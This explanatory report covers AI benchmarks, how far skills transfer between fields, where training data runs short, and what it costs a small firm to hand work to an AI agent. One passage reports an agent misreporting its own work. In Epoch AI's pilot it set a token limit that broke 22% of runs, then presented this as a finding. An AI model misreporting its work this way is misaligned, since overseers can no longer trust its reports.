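
With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be 6%.

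Real scores are less regular, but several analyses have found one large component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, every benchmark contributes to this component in the same direction. The component explains a larger share of the variation in scores in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which both use standard AI benchmarks. It explains a smaller share in *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models the kind of tests psychologists give people.

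| Analysis | Data | Share explained by the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A collection of benchmark results called WILD | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | The scores behind its index of AI capability | About half |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models, human-style cognitive tests | 39% |

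In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores on mental tests. Models look at least as "general" as people on the benchmarks that AI companies watch most closely, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable because they depend on the choice of tests and test-takers. Models look less general on the psychologists' tests. The working-memory measures in *CogBattery* had a correlation of only 0.08 among models, compared with 0.32 among people.

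However, these correlations could arise with no transfer at all. Suppose developers train separately for every field, nothing carries over, and developers with more money train more in all of them. Model i's score on benchmark j is then

score = bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where b reflects the developer's budget and e is everything particular to that model and benchmark. If e is unrelated from one benchmark to the next, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

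r = variance of b / (variance of b + variance of e)

If budgets account for 73% of the variation, every pair of benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.73, even if training in one field does nothing for any other. The actual data are consistent with this explanation. The main component in *CogBattery* correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights, and developers usually train larger models on more data from every field. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because the newer model is better at almost any task.

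The common factor is still useful to a buyer, who can expect a model with better scores to be better at most things that benchmarks measure. But better scores don't guarantee competence in a particular workplace. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The six included the two top models on Epoch's capability index.

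### Training in one field and testing in another

Direct evidence of transfer comes from studies in which researchers control the training. Most of these studies use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts its weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the answers.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other fields too, but training it to imitate worked solutions often reduced its general ability. The researchers also examined more than 20 published models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other fields. The benefit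 to other fields evidently depends on the training method as well as the subject.

How well skill carries over also depends on the field. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that the models' original training text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice elsewhere can bring out ability that is already there. If they are right, reinforcement learning transfers best to fields where a model already has knowledge.

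These 2025 experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and leading developers now train much larger ones on a far wider range of tasks. But in September 2026, Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* still described generalisation from reinforcement learning as "fairly limited", although the research organisation is generally optimistic about rapid AI progress.

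### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something its training did not cover. It has 135 games, each with at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves between turns. The player has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

ARC Prize tried to design games in which prior knowledge would be useless. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers check whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined, in which case the games are probably too similar. They also reject any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some easy opening levels. Only 25 of the games are public,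 and the other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

The score rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical human needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, its score for that level is

score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine ideas from earlier ones.

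The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two people finished each one. All ten players finished the easiest public game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games, so a system scoring 50% would do about as well as an ordinary person.

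When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November, three companies had models that scored close to 100%. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists scores for ARC-AGI-2, the older benchmark of static puzzles.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
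| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

With the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize took the median only from people who completed the level, which made it harder to beat. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used it to plan several moves ahead. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a path-finding program for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

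Some of the low scores in the table may partly reflect the harness. In OpenAI's tests, a harness that preserved reasoning and used compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The choice of harness still matters for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual competition (Faisal, 2026). Both scores are well above the estimate for the average person, but that estimate is based on the public games, which are easier than the ones the models play.

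Models can therefore learn at least one kind of unfamiliar task as efficiently as people. It is less clear whether this comes from transfer from other work or from practice on similar games. The foundation's warning about invented practice tasks applies here too, and the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 took less than two months. The secret games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

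A small system has also done well without training on the test games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard while running a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. It tried short bursts of actions, then recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out, and any reusable scripts. It learned entirely within its context window and files. However, people had made many choices about how the agent should explore and what it should save, and those choices may not help with a different kind of task.

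A harness that helps an AI system with one game may not help with another. In an early experiment, the foundation took harnesses that researchers had built after seeing three of the public games and tested them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one unseen game but stayed at 0% on another.

Success on these games is also expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At that price, an AI system that can learn any small firm's unusual procedure may still cost more than teaching the procedure to a new clerk.

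### Different fields, different time horizons

The games test how a system handles something new. Another approach is to compare progress across fields that already matter to employers, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, did in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

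METR found that time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was 21 to 27 months behind software. If the rates held, computer use would reach software's mid-2025 level in mid-2027. An employer could regard that as a two-year delay rather than a permanent inability. This reasoning applies less well to self-driving, which is improving more slowly and so falling further behind.

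METR had to estimate the human times for some benchmarks, and the levels are now well out of date. The pattern is still evidence against strong transfer. If ability at mathematics and programming carried over fully to operating a computer through its screen, the gap would have been smaller. The similar growth rates could come from modest transfer, or from companies investing in both fields.

### Do people generalise better?

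In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first.

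The claim is that people need fewer examples to learn a skill than AI systems do, and can use what they learn in more situations. One objection is that people don't start from nothing. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has inherited evolved abilities and has had years of practice at seeing and moving. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

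The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against a broad version of the claim. Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person to learn new games, although it had far more prior training. But the games are short, so the results do not show that a model can learn an occupation as quickly as a person, or that practice at one occupation improves its work in another. The studies of reinforcement learning are more directly relevant to Sutskever's point, and in them skills carried over unevenly.

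Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from AI companies' spending on *practice environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The companies pay suppliers to build these to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this preparation pointless, or they won't, which means human-like AI is not close.

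AI companies have kept buying training data, in fields well beyond software. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and says that data suppliers have moved from casual workers to qualified experts. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says the need for so much expert material suggests that models "still lack the critical core of learning".

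The inference from spending is weaker than it looks, though, because even a company whose model learned quickly might teach it Excel in advance. Millions of customers need Excel, and the company has to pay for the training only once. Patel accepts this for common tools but argues that most jobs also need skills specific to one employer. A biologist told Patel about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel answers that nobody would build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

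That example is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on guessing what AI companies believe. Their spending shows that direct practice currently works better than waiting for skills to transfer. It cannot show how much skills transfer, and practice in many different environments may increase transfer. Companies were still buying environments in the months when the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to nearly 100%.

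### Training for each job separately

If AI companies can train models separately for every common task, they might cover most of the economy without human-like generalisation. The question is then whether they can get the data. Forethought divides the possible shortages into three kinds:

- **Quantity:** too few examples of a kind that developers already have, such as ordinary ledgers.
- **Quality:** examples that show the right skill at too low a standard, such as badly kept ledgers.
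- **Coverage:** no examples of the skill at all, such as when developers have finished accounts but no record of how anyone prepared them.

Forethought's essay gives only limited support to the idea of training for each job, although its title suggests that data will not be much of an obstacle. Forethought agrees that today's methods are "very data hungry" and would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. Its optimism depends instead on AI systems first becoming very good at AI research, where their developers can observe the work and collect data easily. The systems would then invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and use it to learn everyone else's job.

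The essay answers the objection that AI systems generalise poorly by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, used the same learning method to master both. Likewise, a training method that AI systems develop on digital tasks could work on jobs those systems have never seen. Developers could check this by inventing the method on some kinds of task and testing it on very different ones, such as using specialised accounting software.

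This is a reasonable argument, and the history of the transformer supports it. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and developers now also use it for images, sound and robot control. But games and software give quick, exact feedback, while the owner of a joinery may not discover for two years that an estimate was too low, and may never learn why a customer went elsewhere. A method that needs few examples could still learn slowly if each one takes that long to produce a result.

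### Jobs without records, and the cost of making them

Forethought mentions a lack of data on operating factory machines, building financial models step by step, and roles so specialised that only one person does them. It doesn't rank occupations by how much data they lack. Other jobs have similar gaps, and the table gives a rough classification.

| Work | Records that usually exist | What is missing |
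|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code, its revisions and automatic tests | Why the team chose one design over another |
| Bookkeeping and financial modelling | Finished accounts and spreadsheets | The steps, abandoned attempts and reasons |
| Operating factory machines | Manuals and sensor readings | What the operator sees, hears and adjusts |
| Joinery, plumbing and home care | Schedules, invoices and some teaching videos | Most of the physical work and conversation |
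| A role that one person holds | That person's files and messages | Anyone else to record |

Office work is much easier to record than physical work, because software can capture a screen cheaply. In physical trades, someone has to wear a camera, and even good video doesn't show how hard a joiner presses on a hand plane. In home care, the people receiving care may also not want to be recorded.

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. It doesn't put a price on this, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the recording company pays each person's full wage, at $50,000 a year:

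1,000 people × 1/3 year × $50,000 = $16.7 million per occupation

The US government's occupational classification has 867 detailed occupations, so covering them all would cost about $14.5 billion. If people recorded their normal work in return for a bonus of 10% of their wages, the cost would be about $1.4 billion. Neither figure includes equipment, legal work, or experts to judge the results, but the largest AI companies could afford even several times as much.

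Three hundred years of experience contains many examples of some tasks but few of others. The objection Forethought considers rests on the assumption that today's methods need millions of examples per job. Suppose a bookkeeper enters 50 invoices on each of 225 working days a year and prepares accounts for one firm.

| Task | Examples from 1,000 bookkeepers in four months | Years of work needed for a million examples |
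|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice | 3.75 million | 89 |
| Preparing month-end accounts | 4,000 | 83,000 |
| Preparing year-end accounts | About 330 | 1 million |

Recording easily produces enough examples of invoices, but 250 times too few of month-end accounts and 3,000 times too few of year-end accounts. Developers could make up part of the shortfall with simulated firms, or rely on skill at invoices carrying over to accounts. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need neither, since a trainee can usually manage the month-end accounts after doing them a few times.

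Companies may also refuse to provide the data. Forethought notes that suppliers of business AI currently win customers by promising never to train on customers' records, because a firm's private knowledge often keeps it ahead of competitors. It expects AI companies to offer very high prices for the data, or to train a separate model that only that firm can use. It acknowledges that firms might not trust a promise of exclusive use, and that employees might resist training their replacements.

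An exclusive model would suit a bank with thousands of staff, but the joinery has one bookkeeper, and four months of recordings would contain only four sets of month-end accounts. Recordings from other firms could teach a model how bookkeepers usually treat timber, but they would not include the owner's rule about offcuts.

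## How much paid work can AI systems complete?

Employers have less reason to care how well an agent remembers, reacts or generalises if it can already do the work they would pay for. Several research groups have tested AI systems on real assignments and judged the results by professional standards. On one set of freelance projects, the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

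### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. To choose the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied 550 pieces of past work. After checking these and adding a few dozen projects from other sources, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories.

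One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone. Another wanted three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts, based on a floor plan and photographs. Other projects included a browser game and a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

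Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. An agent receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Three people separately judge whether the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. In the original tests, the judges agreed 94.4% of the time and took about 11 minutes per judgement. The researchers also checked every pass themselves, and they re-examined 50 random projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed.

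Human judging is slow, but AI judges have proved too generous. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on older models and then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which agents often lack the skill to do.

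### Why agents failed

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were worth less than average, totalling $1,720 of the $143,991 for all projects (1.2%).

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges noted in roughly 400 evaluations. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one piece of work can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected | Example |
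|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Few of these problems look like failures of long-term memory or speed. The house changed within a single project, which suggests that long-term memory was not the cause, and such inconsistencies were especially common when agents used AI tools to generate the material. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

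Agents did better when a project mainly involved text, code, sound or a single image. Some separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, designed logos or built interactive charts to a professional standard.

### The rise to 41.3%

The scores below come from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

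| System | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
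| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Better harnesses and larger budgets explain part of the early rise. In 2025, the researchers limited spending to $30 per project, and their own computer-use agent had a default limit of one hour. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This helped with the weakness Mazeika and colleagues had identified, because the first agent usually overrated its own work.

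The scores may also have risen steeply because one serious flaw is enough for a client to reject a project. Suppose a project has n requirements, and an agent has the same probability q of meeting each one, independently of the others. Then

share of projects accepted = qⁿ

If every project had ten requirements, Manus's score would correspond to a 69% chance of meeting each one, Fable 5.1's to 84% and Fable 5.2's to 92%. At 96%, an agent would complete 66% of projects. Steady progress on individual requirements would therefore look like a sudden jump in finished projects. Real flaws tend to occur together, so these numbers are only illustrative.

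When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the AI models' success rates were no lower for longer projects. The idea of a time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so it fits these projects poorly. In mid-2026, agents could do some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is further evidence that skill carries over unevenly between fields. The results also suggest that losing track of a long project was not the main obstacle, although a project that takes a person a week may not be long for an agent.

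### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in each industry grade the results. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, but it agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another.

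In October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts' quality. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched it by February 2026 and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

Yet GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard. GDPval has many tasks that involve writing, searching the web or office administration, while RLI has more design, video and 3D modelling, and its projects took people more than twice as long on average. RLI also leaves out most writing work, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. In early 2026, someone might have concluded from GDPval alone that AI could do most office work, or from RLI alone that it could do almost none.

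Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context for a task. At work, someone has to supply that context unless the agent has kept it from earlier sessions.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming benchmarks often count a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests, but the people who maintain the program may still reject it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 60% of problems would have produced acceptable code for about 30%.

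FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI agent's code change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code is now the minimum and that the quality of the code matters more. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives an agent a copy of a project's code and one problem to solve. Hidden tests check whether the solution works, and a checklist by the project's maintainers covers whether it breaks anything else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

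In Anthropic's comparison of models on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 49.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (45.5%), GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%). Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%.

### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks from the organisation's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it. A result passed only if Ho would use it, and none passed.

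The most technical task was to rebuild a website that runs Epoch AI's model of the economy, which has more than 40 adjustable settings. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and some features were missing.

Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about forecasts of AI progress, supplying the data and about 40 comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced new ones, and Ho would rather have started again. One reason Ho gives is that Claude knew too little about how Ho likes to write, which a colleague would learn from working together.

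The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas invented the footnotes. Agents have since become much better at operating software. Fable 5.2, for example, scored 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

Epoch AI ran a larger trial in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers graded the results against checklists of what they would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

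That does not mean they could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still designed a cluttered chart. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

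The researchers had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. But the newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard.

### What the tests leave out

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that any agent could attempt and any trained judge could assess, so they excluded a lot of work that depends on memory, speed or generalisation. The table's first two columns come from their selection rules, and the third gives the likely effect on what the benchmark can measure.

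| Excluded from RLI | Example | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| Work that involves talking to clients | Tutoring | Response time and memory of the client |
| Work that requires a team | Project management | Memory of what colleagues decided |
| Open-ended roles | A long-term contractor | Learning over months |
| Work on a client's live systems | Testing a client's website | Adapting to unfamiliar systems |
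| Work whose results take time to appear | Improving a site's search ranking | Learning from delayed results |
| Most writing | Articles and advertising copy | Work that AI often does well |

The remaining projects need almost no memory of earlier work because the researchers made sure that each brief and its files contained everything necessary. They also told agents, "Do not ask any questions." None of the 23 categories is bookkeeping, but an equivalent project at the joinery would include every receipt and bank statement for March and the owner's rule about offcuts. An agent could pass by following the rule as written, but the owner would have had to remember to include it.

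The projects also put agents under little time pressure. The 24-hour limit is more than twice the working time of the median project, so an agent can spend several minutes on a decision and still finish. Tests in real-time games have shown that a capable model can fail badly without that time.

It is harder to say how much new work the projects contain. All but ten of them are secret, and they vary widely. But the categories are public, so developers could train systems on made-up projects in the same categories, as they may have done with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared, provided it had not been fitted too closely to the existing work. A high score alone cannot show that a system meets this condition.

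GDPval has a similar limitation. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole profession's work.

FrontierCode requires some local knowledge because an agent has to follow each project's conventions, but the agent can learn many of these by reading the existing code. Few other workplaces keep such a complete record of how work should be done. Each task also ends after one change, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its design a year later.

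Epoch AI's trial comes closest to an actual job because agents had to gather context and meet a particular employer's standards. But it covers only 11 tasks at one research organisation, and it doesn't show whether a model would do better after six months there. Showing that would require the kind of comparison used to measure gains from experience.

### From single projects to whole jobs

A high score on these tests can make an AI system look more ready for a job than it is. Suppose a share s of a job's working time goes on self-contained assignments like those in a test, and an agent succeeds at a share p of them. If success doesn't depend on the length of the assignment, then

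share of the job the agent can complete alone = s × p

For a designer who spends half the week on such assignments, Fable 5.2's score implies that it could complete about 21% of the job. Someone would still have to check which assignments it had completed correctly.

The rest of the job may also be harder to automate. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. Ho points out that if Claude became better at this, the important skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. That requires responding quickly and having a sense of what listeners will want to know, neither of which a written assignment tests.

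The scores can also understate what AI can do. Agents in RLI cannot ask the client a question or revise a draft after receiving comments, as a freelancer can. METR gives the same reason for not treating its result as a basic limit on what agents can do. RLI also excluded most writing, and Epoch AI removed the chart task. Both choices lower the scores further because they took out work that AI could already do.

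The rapid progress on RLI is also evidence that AI can do a good deal of paid work without continual learning. The number of projects the best system could complete rose from six to 99 in about a year, and none of them depended on what an agent had learned from an earlier client. Firms already buy work this way when they hire a freelancer for a single project. The joinery could send an agent a customer's measurements and photographs and ask for a 3D picture of the new kitchen, with a fair chance of getting something usable. If the customer had already turned down two designs, the owner would need to explain why in the brief.

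## When does it pay to hand a task to an AI system with these limits?

To decide whether to use an agent for a task, an employer can add up the costs of briefing it, running it, checking its work and retrying after failures, then compare the total with the wage for the same task.

### The cost of a month's accounts

Let p be the share of runs that succeed. If each run has the same chance of success whatever happened before, the agent needs 1/p runs on average to produce one good result. The employer pays for a run and a check each time, so

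cost with the agent = briefing cost + (running cost + checking cost) / p

*Briefing cost* is the briefing time priced at the worker's wage. *Running cost* is what the provider charges for one attempt.

Suppose the joinery's month-end accounts take a bookkeeper 4 hours at $40 an hour, which comes to $160. One run of the agent costs $5, checking the result takes half an hour ($20), and 70% of runs succeed. All these figures are illustrative. Runs and checks then cost

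(5 + 20) / 0.7 = $35.71

That leaves $124.29 for briefing, so the agent is cheaper as long as briefing takes less than about 3.1 hours a month.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Runs and checks | Monthly saving from the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.71 | – |
| Runs become free | $28.57 | $7.14 |
| 90% of runs succeed | $27.78 | $7.94 |
| Each check takes half as long | $21.43 | $14.29 |
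| Briefing takes one hour less | $35.71 | $40.00 |

A better or cheaper model would save the joinery about $8 a month, while an hour less of explaining would save about $40. The choice of model would matter more for a task that needs little explanation and many expensive runs.

The calculation assumes that retries are independent, which is reasonable for random slips. But an agent that fails because it lacks the owner's timber rule will fail the same way next time. If every failure were like this, the owner should stop after one failed run and have the bookkeeper do the accounts. The average cost would then be $25 + 0.3 × $160 = $73, and the agent would be worth using only if briefing took less than about 2.2 hours. Failures caused by gaps in memory or generalisation can therefore cost more than random slips, even at the same success rate.

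It also assumes that checks catch every failure. If they miss one failure in ten, about 4% of the sets of accounts the owner accepts will be wrong. If each wrong set costs $1,000 to fix, that adds an average of $41 a month, more than the runs and checks cost together. A bookkeeper makes mistakes too, so only the agent's extra mistakes should count against it.

The joinery saves the $160 only if it can use the bookkeeper's four hours for something else or stop paying for them. If the bookkeeper has to stay at the desk to answer the phone, and only half the freed time is useful, the limit on briefing time falls to 1.1 hours.

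The comparison should count people's failed attempts as well. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model faster, takes people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR called the figure very uncertain. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so an employer who counted only the time spent on successful ideas would greatly underestimate what human work costs.

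### Briefing once or every month

An agent that starts afresh each month needs the whole briefing again. Suppose it takes the joinery's owner four hours to explain the customers, the suppliers and the firm's rules. If the agent keeps notes, the owner explains everything once and then spends half an hour a month correcting and updating the notes.

| Who does the accounts | First month | Each later month | First year |
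|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $160 | $160 | $1,920 |
| Agent, briefed from scratch | $196 | $196 | $2,349 |
| Agent with notes | $196 | $56 | $809 |

The agent is equally good at accounting with or without notes. Without them it costs the joinery $429 a year more than the bookkeeper, and with them it saves $1,111. The notes save money because the work repeats. For a one-off project, such as an advertisement, the employer bears the full cost of briefing the agent and gets only one result.

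Writing down a rule also has to be worth the time. A rule that takes ten minutes to write and saves two minutes a month makes up that time in five months. A rule for an exception that comes up every few years may never make up the time, and a job may have hundreds of such exceptions.

Other knowledge is hard to write down. The owner may not think to mention something long obvious to them, such as that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. The agent may then enter both copies, and the owner discovers the missing instruction only by finding the mistake. Some knowledge is a judgement formed from many cases, like the sense of style that Anson Ho's comments failed to convey to Claude. Some changes too fast to keep up to date in notes, such as which customer is angry this week.

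The effort of briefing someone also affects how firms divide work between people. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) finds that AI can change which tasks are grouped into a job by reducing the context lost between workers, even if it automates none of those tasks. For example, an owner who keeps the books because they are too hard to explain might use an agent's notes to brief a part-time bookkeeper.

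### What experience is worth in people

Studies of new employees give some idea of what an employer loses if a worker never learns from experience. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses Safelite's records of how many windscreens each of its fitters installed. Safelite was then the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. For 1,225 fitters, the records start when they were hired and cover up to 19 months.

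Output rose by 53% over the first year. The published version, *Tenure and output* (2008), puts this gain in the first eight months. The researchers compared each fitter's output with the same fitter's earlier output, so the gain doesn't come from weak fitters leaving.

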